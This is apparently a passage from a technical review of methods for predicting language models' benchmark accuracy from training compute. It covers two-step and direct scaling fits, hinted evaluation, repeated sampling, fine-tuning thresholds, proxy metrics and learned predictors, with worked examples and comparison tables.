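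OpenAI also predicted results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. This forecast took one step:

−average of log(pass rate) = A/C^α

A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that succeed. The team set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and registered its forecasts before training finished. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate. Most of the other forecasts were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

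The accuracy that most people quote is an average of pass rates, not of their logarithms. If a model solves one problem on 90% of attempts and another on 10%, its average pass rate is 50%, but the average logarithm corresponds to a pass rate of 30%. To convert the average logarithm into accuracy, a forecaster also needs to know how the pass rates are spread across problems.

Meta used the two-step method for its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, as *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes. The ladder ran from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOPs, and the target was 3.8 × 10²⁵, 3,800 times the largest run. For the first step, Meta fitted a straight line to task loss, with no term for irreducible loss. For the second, it added Llama 2 models, which had used more compute but had a different data mixture and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult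 school science questions, the forecast slightly underestimated the final accuracy. Meta doesn't report the size of the gap, and one benchmark is too few to show that the method is reliable.

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tested the method more thoroughly. They trained 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and used them to predict how two target models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, would score on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. Training all the small models took less than 1% of the compute used to train the two targets. By our calculation, the targets took about 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest small run. Both targets were trained on far more text than is optimal for their size, so the first step had separate terms for parameters and tokens, like the usual scaling law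 for pretraining loss.

The table shows the forecasts for the 13-billion-parameter model.

| Benchmark | Questions | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 51.3% | 51.6% | 0.3 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 85.3% | 83.2% | 2.1 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 82.1% | 83.0% | 0.9 |
| Social IQa | 1,954 | 59.9% | 61.6% | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 77.6% | 74.1% | 3.5 |
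| OpenBookQA | 500 | 44.9% | 48.6% | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 77.2% | 87.2% | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 52.7% | 63.8% | 11.1 |

The average error was 4.2 points. On the two ARC benchmarks, the first step overestimated task loss, and the second underestimated accuracy even when given the true task loss, so the errors added up. On Social IQa, the first step also overestimated task loss, but the second overestimated accuracy, so the final forecast was close.

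These errors were hard to foresee from the fit to the ladder. The first step's formula matched the small models' task losses to within 1.2% on every benchmark, but its predictions of the 13-billion-parameter model's task loss were off by 6.6% on average.

Two of the team's choices kept the small models informative. In the usual multiple-choice format, a model sees all the options and answers with a letter, which models can't do reliably until they have several billion parameters. Bhagia and colleagues instead compared the probabilities that a model gave to the text of each option. They also added an invented data point to the second step, with a task loss of zero and an accuracy of 100%. This point reflects prior knowledge, because a model that gives all its probability to the right answers can't get any wrong. It kept the fitted curve from being badly wrong when the small models' accuracy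 was barely above chance.

### Fitting accuracy directly to compute

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that the intermediate loss does more harm than good. Their direct method fits one formula with two constants:

−log Q = A/C^α

Q is accuracy, rescaled for multiple-choice benchmarks so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1. The formula resembles OpenAI's, but uses the logarithm of the overall accuracy instead of an average over problems. It applies when every run has the same ratio of training tokens to parameters, which was 20 in the main experiments.

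On the invented benchmark, rescaled accuracy is 12.4% at 10²¹ FLOPs and 37.6% at 10²², so −log Q is 2.09 and 0.98. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies −log Q by 0.47. At 10²⁴ FLOPs, −log Q would be 0.22, which gives a rescaled accuracy of 80.6%, or an ordinary accuracy of 85.5%. The two-step formulas gave 83.2%. At 10²⁰ FLOPs the two methods differ by only 0.4 points, so it would be hard to tell from the ladder which is better. With unlimited compute, the direct formula goes to 100%, while the two-step forecast levels off at 96.4% because some task loss is irreducible.

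Other formulas give similar curves. *Universal scaling law* (2026) fits a power law to the logarithm of (accuracy − floor)/(1 − accuracy) and finds this similar to fitting an S-shaped curve directly to accuracy.

Krajewski and colleagues trained 130 models, the largest with 17 billion parameters, and tested them on twelve benchmarks. They fitted the formulas to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, then predicted accuracy for runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The table compares average errors on the larger runs.

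| Method | Error in percentage points | Error as a share of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, power law | 1.5 | 2.0% |
| Direct, power law with one bend | 2.0 | 2.7% |
| Two-step, straight line from loss to accuracy | 4.4 | 6.7% |
| Two-step, S-shaped curve from loss to accuracy | 4.7 | 6.4% |

In a separate table in the paper, the direct power law has an average error of 2.0 points over the twelve benchmarks, so the comparison above probably covers fewer of them. The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the two-step method's larger errors to compounding mistakes. On ARC-Challenge, the two-step method with an S-shaped curve fitted the smaller runs better than the power law with a bend did, but extrapolated worse.

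This doesn't settle which method is better. Bhagia and colleagues had also tried predicting accuracy directly, in one step. It helped on some benchmarks but did worse than two steps on MMLU and HellaSwag, the ones they cared about most. They were also extrapolating much further. The direct method's advantage at 6.7 times the compute may not hold at 200 times, where it has had no comparable test.

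Krajewski and colleagues extended their formula to other ratios of tokens to parameters by replacing A/C^α with one term for parameters and one for tokens. The extended formula's average error on held-out runs was 1.8 points. For programming benchmarks, they also modelled the chance of solving a problem within k attempts, with an average error of 2.8 points. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) likewise fits a separate power law for each k, and treats k as a way to change how predictable the results are. A model that solves a problem on 0.1% of attempts has a 9.5% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts.

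The direct formula assumes that a large enough model would answer every question correctly. This is false for benchmarks with ambiguous or wrongly marked questions, so Krajewski and colleagues also offer a version that caps accuracy below 100%. The formula is empirical, and they acknowledge that they have no mechanistic explanation for it.

### Delphi's long extrapolation

Will Held and the Marin Community designed Delphi, the open ladder whose loss forecast came within 0.2%, to be predictable. Its recipe sets every training choice from the compute budget. For example, a fixed rule lowers the learning rate as the number of tokens grows. Using the same recipe for every run should reduce the risk that the trend partly reflects some runs being tuned better than others.

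The largest model has 25 billion parameters and trained on about 600 billion tokens. By the team's count, the forecast used 300 times less compute than the run. The team registered its forecast in advance, so it could not choose a formula after seeing the answer. This is the closest that scaling laws have come to O'Hagan's test of an emulator, though it checks only one number. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) describes a later case, in which the team forecast a loss of 2.252 for a model that uses only 16 billion of its 129 billion parameters at a time. The run reached a lower, and therefore better, loss, so the forecast was too high.

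Held and colleagues forecast accuracy on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K with the two-step method. The first step used Delphi's own runs, but the second had to use other developers' models. Below about 10²¹ FLOPs, Delphi's accuracy stays near chance while the probabilities it gives to correct answers improve smoothly. The runs used for the loss forecast are all smaller than that, so they contain almost no information about where accuracy starts to rise or how steeply. Fitting GSM8K accuracy directly to compute doesn't solve the problem, even with larger runs. When van Adrichem and colleagues fitted an ordinary curve to Delphi models of up to 10²² FLOPs, the forecast for the largest model was 12 points below its score of 25.9%.

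Using other models to fit the second step, which predicts accuracy from task loss, turns a long extrapolation into something closer to interpolation if some of those models have a task loss near the target's. This assumes that Delphi would get the same accuracy as those models at the same task loss, even though they trained on different text.

### How often accuracy scales predictably

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, questioned whether most benchmarks follow a simple formula at all. They went back to 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study and sorted them by how accuracy changed as pretraining loss fell. They counted a task as predictable if accuracy followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as

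accuracy = a exp(c × loss) + b

Only 18 tasks, or 39%, met this standard. The other 28 fell into five groups.

| Group | What happens to accuracy as models improve |
|---|---|
| Inverse | It falls |
| Nonmonotonic | It changes direction |
| Noisy | It rises, but with a lot of scatter |
| Trendless | It shows no clear pattern |
| Breakthrough | It follows an S-shaped curve, which is hard to extrapolate |

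These counts don't translate directly into a failure rate for the two-step method, because its second step fits an S-shaped curve. The method also uses the loss on the benchmark's own answers, which should be more closely related to accuracy than a general pretraining loss is. But the formula helps with a breakthrough task only if some models in the ladder are already on the rising part of the curve. It can't help with the inverse, nonmonotonic or trendless groups.

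Lourie, Hu and Cho also showed that the trend depends on seemingly unimportant choices, such as which common text researchers use to measure the loss of models trained on different collections. When that text came from C4, a large collection of web pages, models trained on C4 followed the same curve on HellaSwag as models trained on another collection, RedPajama. When the text was computer code, the C4 models appeared much better. On CoQA, a set of questions asked in conversation, the same change reversed which training collection looked better.

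Finally, they compared ten tasks that two groups of researchers had both used. Three of them showed different trends in the two sets of results:

- CommonsenseQA was nonmonotonic in one set but scaled cleanly in the other. The two groups had used different numbers of answer options, among other differences.
- MMLU rose in both sets, but the shape of the curve and the amount of noise were very different.
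- BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, looked trendless in one set only because the models there covered too narrow a range of loss.

The 39% comes from one set of models and tasks, so it is not an estimate for benchmarks in general. Lourie, Hu and Cho say their finding applies to current practice, and they think better techniques might overcome some of the difficulties.

### Making accuracy easier to predict

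Some of the irregularity comes from the way researchers measure accuracy. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the unpredictability of multiple-choice accuracy to the probability that models assign to wrong answers. For example, a small model might assign 30% to the right answer and 25% to the most likely wrong answer, while a larger model assigns them 40% and 45%. The larger model has a lower task loss but gets the question wrong. A forecast that uses only the probability of the right answer can't predict this error.

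A metric that contains more information can therefore help. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) extrapolated the ARC-Challenge accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from earlier points in training. The error was 2 percentage points with the new metric, 7 with an S-shaped curve and 13 with an exponential in the loss. The test followed only one model, so it doesn't show that the metric would work as well across model sizes. Lourie and colleagues accept in their 2026 follow-up that well-chosen metrics reduce the irregularity, but conclude that they don't eliminate it.

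Noise is easier to reduce. A developer can train several models at each budget with different random seeds and average their scores, as van Adrichem and colleagues did with three seeds at every Delphi budget except the largest. Bhagia and colleagues instead averaged over the last few saved versions of each model, which takes less compute. Their forecasts were worst on benchmarks where accuracy varied a lot between saved versions.

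But averaging can't remove an error that comes from the formula. In the forecasts for the 13-billion-parameter model, the 3.7-point error on OpenBookQA could be mostly luck on individual questions. With 500 questions and an accuracy near 50%, such luck has a standard deviation of at most about 2.2 points. The 11.1-point error on ARC-Challenge is too large to be mostly luck, because the standard deviation there is at most about 1.4 points.

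Forecasts also depend on how developers train the small models. In Lourie and colleagues' 2026 experiments on pretraining loss, lowering the learning rate towards the end of each run reduced the squared error of the extrapolation by 98%. They point out that accuracy forecasts inherit such problems from the loss and add their own. Some tasks that looked unpredictable in the 2025 analysis might therefore look more predictable with a ladder of more carefully trained small models, but nobody has repeated the count on one.

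A developer can also exclude models at the floor, whose scores are mostly noise. Krajewski and colleagues used only runs at least 5 points above chance, and OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once, given enough attempts. This makes the fit more stable but leaves fewer points and a longer gap to the target. The compute a model needs to rise above the floor also depends on its training data. When Krajewski and colleagues trained a second ladder on C4 alone, the formula still fitted eight general benchmarks well, but the models scored at chance on mathematics and programming.

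Bhagia and colleagues left out two benchmarks, BoolQ and Winogrande, because accuracy on them did not improve consistently within the ladder. That was reasonable, but it means their average error of 4.2 points applies only to benchmarks already screened for predictability. A safety team interested in a particular dangerous ability can't replace it with one that is easier to forecast.

### The formula as an emulator

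A developer who uses a fitted formula alone is keeping the prior mean from the worked example without the GP, in effect setting the discrepancy to zero at every scale. Any error bars then reflect only noise and uncertainty about the constants, assuming the formula is right. Krajewski and colleagues don't give error bars of even this kind, and list calibrated prediction intervals as future work.

The formula's fitted constants can themselves be very uncertain. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* that when every run in a ladder has the same ratio of tokens to parameters, tiny changes in the data can produce very different constants. A developer can detect this uncertainty by refitting the formula to random subsets of the runs. But every refit uses the same formula, so if it has the wrong shape,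 the refits may all give similar wrong predictions.

Theory determines both ends of the formula's S-shaped curve, because an untrained model scores at chance and a model that gives all its probability to the right answers scores 100%. Neither this reasoning nor the theories of scaling exponents can determine where the curve rises between those ends or how steeply, and this rise is where a small error in loss changes accuracy most.

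A developer could add a discrepancy and set its size from the errors in past forecasts. The first step of Bhagia and colleagues' method missed the larger target's task loss by 6.6% on average. On the invented benchmark, whose target is 100 times the largest run in the table, allowing for twice that error in either direction turns the forecast of 83% into a range from 69% to 92%. The eight errors in their final forecasts give a similar allowance, since their root mean square is 5.7 points and a 95% interval would therefore extend about 11 points either way. This is only a rough guide, because it comes from one model and eight partly similar benchmarks, but it probably reflects the uncertainty better than an interval calculated from the fit to the ladder.

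Even a wide interval of this kind is reliable only if future errors resemble past ones. The GPT-4 report includes a task, Hindsight Neglect, on which earlier models had become less accurate as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed that trend. The task asks whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out. A formula in which accuracy rises with scale could not have described the earlier models' decline, and one fitted to that decline would have predicted that GPT-4 would do even worse.

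## When small models score near zero

The formulas in the previous section work only if some models are on the rising part of the curve. On a hard benchmark, every model in the ladder may score near zero, and then many S-shaped curves fit the scores about equally well.

Suppose a model trained with 10²⁰ FLOPs solves 1% of a benchmark of 256 problems. On one S-shaped curve, a model with a tenth of the compute solves 0.1% of them, and on another it solves 0.4%. With one attempt per problem, the smaller model should get about 0.3 answers right on the first curve and 1 on the second, a difference too small to show which curve is right. At 10²³ FLOPs, the first curve predicts 91% accuracy and the second predicts 14%.

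van Adrichem and colleagues saw this happen with Qwen2.5, a family of open models, on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. A standard S-shaped curve fitted to the two smallest models predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would solve nearly 100% of the problems. It solved 12%.

Noise probably explains much of this error. The team gave each model ten attempts at each of 60 problems. In a much larger sample, the two smallest models succeeded on about 0.2% and 0.7% of attempts, so in 600 attempts we would expect about one success from the smaller model and four from the other. The smaller model has about a one-in-three chance of getting none, which would make the fitted curve almost vertical. We calculate that a curve through the success rates from the larger sample would have predicted about 20% for the largest model.

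### Hints

Van Adrichem and colleagues' solution is to make the benchmark easier by a controlled amount. The hint level, H, measures how much help a model gets, and H = 0 is the original benchmark. They tried three kinds of help:

- Truncation puts the first part of a correct solution in the prompt. At H = 0.3, the model sees the first 30%.
- Masking puts the whole solution in the prompt but hides a random share of the words, which is 70% at H = 0.3.
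- Logit mixing uses a stronger model, the teacher. The method adds H times the teacher's scores for the possible next tokens, called logits, to the model's own before choosing one.

For truncation and masking, the team removed the final answer from the solutions so that a model couldn't simply copy it.

As an example of logit mixing, suppose there are only two possible tokens and the model scores the wrong one 2 points higher, which gives the right token a 12% chance. If the teacher scores the right token 4 points higher, the two are equally likely at H = 0.5, and the right token has an 88% chance at H = 1.

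With truncation and masking, accuracy rose smoothly with the hint level, and larger models generally scored higher than smaller ones. With half the words of the solution visible, every Delphi model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs upwards scored above 7% on GSM8K, whereas without hints the models score near zero until about 10²² FLOPs.

Some kinds of help would be useless for forecasting. If the team had simply given a model the right answer with probability H, its accuracy would have been

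accuracy = H + (1 − H) × accuracy without hints

If all models that score zero without hints get the same score with them, the hinted scores don't show how close each model was to solving the problems. Van Adrichem and colleagues prove that no forecast based on such scores can beat the best forecast from the unhinted scores alone. A useful hint therefore has to help some of the zero-scoring models more than others.

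### One formula for compute and hints

The team fitted a single formula to the scores of all the small models at all hint levels:

accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B) / (1 + exp(−(β₁x + β₂H + β₃))))

Here x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, F is the floor, and B and A are the lower and upper ends of the S-shaped curve. To forecast a large model's score on the original benchmark, the developer sets x to that model's value and H to zero.

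The formula assumes that the effects of compute and hints add up, so one unit of H always has the same effect as increasing compute by β₂/β₁ orders of magnitude. An invented example, with F and B set to 0 and A set to 1, shows how to make a forecast with the formula.

| Training compute (FLOPs) | No hint | H = 0.5 | H = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 0.1% | 1.1% | 11.9% |
| 10²⁰ | 0.4% | 4.7% | 37.8% |
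| 10²³ (target) | 26.9% | not trained | not trained |

Log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), are easiest to work with because they turn the S-shaped curve into a straight line. With the full hint, ten times the compute raises the log-odds from −2.0 to −0.5, so β₁ is 1.5. For the larger model, removing half the hint lowers them from −0.5 to −3.0, so β₂ is 5. Starting from −0.5, the remaining three powers of ten in compute add 4.5, and removing the whole hint subtracts 5. The resulting log-odds are −1.0, a probability of 26.9%, and the calculation didn't use any of the near-zero scores.

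The extrapolation assumed that the second half of the hint raises the log-odds by 2.5, as much as the first half does. If removing the second half lowers them by 3.5 instead, the true accuracy at the target is 12%. If it lowers them by 1.5, the true accuracy is 50%. In principle, the small models' scores without hints could distinguish these cases, because the model at 10²⁰ FLOPs would score 0.15% in the first case and 1.1% in the second, rather than 0.4%. On a real benchmark, the floor may hide these differences. Delphi models below 10²² FLOPs score between 0.5% and 2% on GSM8K without hints, and the fitted value of F was 2.5%.

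### Forecasting the largest Delphi model

Logit mixing gave the best results on Delphi, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the teacher and the full solution in the teacher's prompt. Van Adrichem and colleagues forecast the GSM8K accuracy of the 10²³-FLOP model to within 3 percentage points of its actual 25.9%, using Delphi models of at most 10²⁰ FLOPs. A standard curve fitted to the same models was 13 points too low. Over nine fits that used progressively more of the ladder, the hinted forecast's error averaged 3.3 points and was at most 6.6.

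The standard forecast is too low according to the paper's abstract but too high according to the caption of its first figure. Both can be right because they refer to different fits. The abstract's forecast uses models of up to 10²⁰ FLOPs, while the caption's uses only the three smallest models, the largest of which had 5,600 times less compute than the target. So even the direction of the standard curve's error depends on which near-zero scores the fit includes.

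Truncation and masking were less reliable on Delphi. When extrapolating more than tenfold, masking gave forecasts that were much too low, and truncation gave forecasts that were much too high. Averaging the two worked well, but the errors may not cancel on another benchmark. Truncation also did little to raise the weakest models' scores. Even with the whole solution in the prompt, no Delphi model below 10²² FLOPs scored more than 12%.

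### Results for other model families

The team also tested truncation and masking on released Qwen and Gemma chat models, using AIME and part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. Across Qwen, Gemma and Delphi, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 points with the standard curve. The averaged forecast from the two smallest models was off by 3.0 points for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

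The standard curve is an easy baseline to beat when scores are this low. In the Qwen2.5 example, the curve was off by 88 points, while a forecaster who ignored the data and predicted zero would have been off by 12. The main comparison left out cases where every model scored zero and cases where every model scored above zero. The median errors are therefore most relevant to benchmarks where the small models fail and the large ones have begun to succeed, and a forecaster can't know in advance whether a benchmark will fit that pattern.

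Only Delphi is a true scaling ladder. Developers of the other families may have changed the data or the later training from one size to the next, so we can't tell how much of the error comes from the formula and how much from such changes. The forecasts also have no error bars, so we can't check their coverage.

### What hinted forecasts require

The accuracy of the Delphi forecasts depended on repeated training runs. With only the original seed at each budget instead of three seeds, the average error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points, not far below the standard curve's 13-point error. Training small models with extra seeds is practical, but a developer who already has a series of models trained with one seed each can expect much less accurate forecasts.

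Truncation and masking also require a correct solution to every problem. For AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, van Adrichem and colleagues got solutions from leading models and kept only the problems for which they could get a correct one. They used 176 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, although they also excluded some for other reasons, such as containing images. A safety team could use solutions written by human experts, but for a dangerous task this would mean writing instructions for carrying it out.

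Logit mixing needs a teacher that is better at the task and splits text into the same tokens. Even then, it can help small models more than large ones. Small Qwen2.5 models spread their scores more evenly over possible tokens than large ones do, so the same H gave the teacher more influence over them, and at intermediate hint levels they scored higher on the task than the larger models. Rescaling the teacher's token scores largely fixed this and reduced the forecast error for the 32-billion-parameter model from 6.4 to 4.8 points, but the team chose the correction after seeing the problem.

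### Other ways off the floor

In emulator terms, the hint level is an extra input. The emulator still extrapolates in compute, but it can now use hint levels at which the small models' scores differ. Other remedies add different inputs, or add outputs that change more smoothly than accuracy, much as multi-fidelity emulation uses a fast simulator to learn about a slow one. In every case, the forecaster has to assume that the relationship between the added quantity and the target score stays the same at larger scale.

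| Remedy | What it adds | What must hold at larger scale |
|---|---|---|
| Hints | Input: amount of help | Help is worth a fixed amount of compute |
| Repeated sampling | Input: number of attempts | Rare successes become common at the predicted rate |
| Fine-tuning on the task | Input: number of training examples | The effect of fewer examples continues down to almost none |
| Likelihood of the correct answer | Output: probability given to known text | The same likelihood means the same accuracy |
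| Proxy metrics | Output: statistics of token predictions | The same statistic means the same accuracy |

### More attempts

A model that scores zero may just need more attempts. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, let a model keep trying each problem until it succeeded once or twice, up to a limit of about 100,000 attempts. The number of successes divided by the number of attempts estimates its success rate. On three tasks, these rates followed the formula

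success rate = exp(−c/N^α)

where N is the number of parameters. It has the same shape as Krajewski and colleagues' direct formula, with model size in place of compute.

The team used models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters to predict that a 2.4-billion-parameter model would succeed on 5.987% of attempts at HumanEval. The actual rate was 5.990%. This was the best of four forecasts, and the other three had relative errors of about 2%, 3% and 19%. To get this accuracy, the team fitted a separate curve to each problem and used the likelihood of the correct solution for problems that the small models almost never solved. The extrapolation was also short, to about 2.6 times the compute of the largest model in the fit.

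The formula failed on a set of eight tasks in which a model has to pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples. On five of them, the success rate rose faster than the formula allows, by a growing margin, so a forecast from the small models would have been too low. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded, even with 100,000 attempts. The method also doesn't suit multiple-choice questions, where lucky guesses hide small improvements.

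More attempts don't necessarily allow a longer extrapolation. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* used Pythia models to predict the chance of solving a GSM8K problem within k attempts. For k of 1 or 100, forecasts from compute were reliable only if the largest model in the fit was within about two orders of magnitude of the target's compute. For k = 10,000, it had to be within about one and a half orders of magnitude. Van Adrichem and colleagues treated the number of attempts as a hint level, and their forecasts were generally better than those from the standard curve but worse than those from truncation and masking.

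Cost also limits the number of attempts. Van Adrichem and colleagues put the cost of one attempt by a leading model at $3,000 to $5,000 on a hacking test run by the UK's AI Security Institute. Small models are cheaper to run, but thousands of attempts at a test this long would probably still cost too much.

### Training on the task

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, gave small models extra training on examples of the task itself. Accuracy then began to rise at a higher pretraining loss, meaning in a weaker model, and more examples moved this point further. The team modelled accuracy as flat up to a threshold loss E and rising in a straight line beyond it:

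accuracy = B + A × max(E − loss, 0)

E = k(log D)^α + c

D is the number of training examples. Setting D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives the threshold for a model without the extra training.

The team fitted this to partly trained versions of one 3-billion-parameter model and checked it on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On four benchmarks, the predicted loss threshold was within 0.1 of the true one. When the team removed the best small models from the fit, the method could extrapolate to about four times the compute on MMLU and GSM8K, but only about twice on the other two. An error of 0.1 in loss can mean a large difference in model size. For Llama 2, the team predicted that accuracy on a difficult programming benchmark would start to rise at a loss about 0.15 below that of the 70-billion-parameter model, which corresponds to a model with about 325 billion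 parameters.

Snell and colleagues predict the point at which accuracy starts to rise from near zero, but not how high it will go. This may give a safety team early warning. However, the method requires training data for the dangerous task, and Snell and colleagues warn that it may work less well for agents, which may have to combine many skills.

### Likelihood of the correct answer

A model that never solves a problem still gives some probability to the correct answer, and that probability usually grows steadily with compute. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* measured how much this relationship weakens when probabilities are converted to accuracy. On about 90% of ARC-Challenge questions, the logarithm of the correct answer's probability had a correlation above 0.75 with compute. When the probabilities were rescaled so that the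 listed options added up to 100%, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high, and accuracy was even less closely correlated with compute. The Brier score, a smoother measure than accuracy calculated from the same rescaled probabilities, did little or no better than those probabilities.

For problems without listed options, researchers can use the likelihood a model assigns to a written solution. In the Pythia experiments, the formula linking this likelihood to success on GSM8K had nearly the same constants when fitted to models with up to 100,000 times less compute than the target. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, the formula's exponent was stable over only about a 100-fold range of compute. The resulting forecasts were about as accurate as forecasts based on compute. To make such a forecast before training the large model, a developer would also have to predict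 the likelihood it will assign to the solutions, which adds another source of error.

The two-step method from the previous section has the same problem when scores are near zero. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried it on Delphi, using the likelihood of GSM8K solutions as the intermediate measure. When they fitted both steps to small Delphi models, the forecast was almost a flat line at zero, with errors of 16 to 24 points. Adding eleven stronger models from other developers fixed the second step, but forecasts from the smallest models were still poor because small errors in the predicted likelihood caused large errors in the predicted accuracy. A developer training the most capable model yet would have no stronger models to add.

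### Proxy metrics from token statistics

The average likelihood of a solution gives every token equal weight, although some tokens are better indicators of ability than others. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* therefore combines ten statistics with eight ways of weighting tokens to get 80 proxy metrics. One of them measures how often the expert's next token is among the model's five most likely choices, with more weight on common tokens. The model only has to process the expert's solution, not generate its own, so the method takes little compute and works even if the model can't solve the problem.

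These metrics are good at comparing models. On six difficult reasoning benchmarks, a weighted combination of them ranked 18 models with an average rank correlation of 0.81 with their true order, compared with 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text. A rank correlation of 1 means identical order, and 0 means no relationship. In another test, tiny models trained on 25 collections of text correctly predicted more than 85% of the time which of two collections would produce the better 1-billion-parameter model, using about 0.001% of that model's training compute.

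The evidence for forecasting scores is thinner. The ARC-Challenge forecast from the previous section was one of ten that the team made for the same model, all on multiple-choice benchmarks. Each used the model's first 80,000 training steps, an 18-fold extrapolation. The average error was 2.4 points with the proxy metrics, 5.9 with loss and 5.5 with compute, but the proxy metrics were the most accurate on only five of the ten benchmarks. The benchmarks were also fairly easy, so the test doesn't show whether the metrics can predict when a larger model will start to score above the floor on a hard one.

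No single metric was best everywhere. To choose among the 80 metrics, the developer needs results on other tasks or earlier checkpoints and has to assume that the metric that worked there will also work on the target.

### Coding agents

Tests of agents are especially hard for base models, which have finished pretraining but have not yet learned to follow instructions or use tools. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) wanted to know which base models would become good coding agents after further training. They replayed leading models' successful attempts at fixing software and found the first edit after which the program passed its tests. They gave each base model everything before that edit, much like a truncation hint, and measured the likelihood it gave to the successful edit, whether it could pick that edit out from failed ones, and whether it could write a working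 edit in up to 16 attempts.

Across ten base models, the three scores had rank correlations of 0.96, 0.90 and 0.99 with the trained models' results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The base models' HumanEval scores had a correlation of −0.39. Encouragingly, the method worked even though developers had trained the models differently after pretraining. But Yu and colleagues ranked existing models and didn't forecast their scores. If every trained model had solved half as many problems, the rank correlations would have been the same.

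## Predictors learned from other models' results

Developers have published results for thousands of trained models, and a forecaster can fit a data-driven predictor to these results instead of choosing a formula, much as the drainage emulator learned its shapes from output curves. How well the predictor works for a new model depends on how that model differs from the earlier ones. It may be larger, belong to a new family (a developer's series of related models), or have been trained with a new method. Accurate predictions for models that differ in one of these ways are little evidence that the predictor will work for models that differ in another.

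### A network trained on accuracy curves

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a neural network called NeuNeu to predict the rest of a benchmark's accuracy curve from the first part of a training run. Its first input is the accuracies measured so far, along with the compute used between measurements and the compute remaining before the point it has to predict. Its second input is the probability that the latest checkpoint of the model being trained gives to each of 256,000 tokens in a fixed sample of text.

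A scaling law would use only the average loss on such a sample, which discards information. One model might give every token a probability of 37%, while another gives half the tokens 61% and the other half 22%. Both have an average loss of 1.0, but they may be good at different things. NeuNeu receives all the probabilities and learns which patterns in them predict future accuracy. It outputs five percentiles of that accuracy, from the 10th to the 90th, so every forecast has error bars.

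NeuNeu's training data came from DataDecide, a public collection of small models. Hu and colleagues used six model sizes, from 90 million to 1 billion parameters, each trained on 24 collections of text. With 66 benchmark tasks, this gave 9,504 accuracy curves. They tested NeuNeu on runs with a new random seed, runs with a collection of text absent from its training data, and models from other families. In each case, it received the first 20% of the run and predicted the rest.

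Its average error was 1.99 percentage points. An S-curve that maps loss to accuracy, as in the second step of the two-step method, had an error of 3.56 points. The table gives the errors on five of the benchmarks, in percentage points. LC-PFN is a prior-data fitted network that other researchers had trained on synthetic learning curves.

| Benchmark | Average of past accuracies | S-curve | LC-PFN | NeuNeu without token probabilities | NeuNeu |
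|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 6.6 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 5.3 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| MMLU | 3.9 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 8.8 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| BoolQ | 7.0 | 6.5 | 6.4 | 5.7 | 5.3 |

The comparison between NeuNeu and the S-curve gave each method an advantage. Hu and colleagues gave the S-curve the true loss at every future point, which no real forecaster would have. But the S-curve received no accuracies from the run it was predicting, whereas NeuNeu received a fifth of that run's accuracy curve. This matters most for new model families, where the S-curve's error was around four times its error on new seeds. If a new family gets a different accuracy at the same loss, a fixed S-curve can't adjust, while NeuNeu can infer the difference from the first few measurements.

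Without token probabilities, NeuNeu still achieved about 90% of its improvement over the S-curve. Most of the gain therefore came from the start of the accuracy curve and from what the network had learned about how such curves continue. We can't separate these two contributions because the study doesn't include the simplest forecast that uses the same information, which is to repeat the last measured accuracy.

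The test models included Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, 12 times as many as the largest model in the training data. Another larger model, OLMo-Hybrid-7B, also had a new architecture, which combines the attention layers of a transformer with recurrent layers. The results on these models are good evidence that the predictor carries over to larger models and new families. However, the extrapolation within each run was at most fivefold, because the forecast began after a fifth of the training. A developer could not use the predictor to decide whether to start a large run, and a model that is one-fifth trained may already have the ability that a safety team is worried about.

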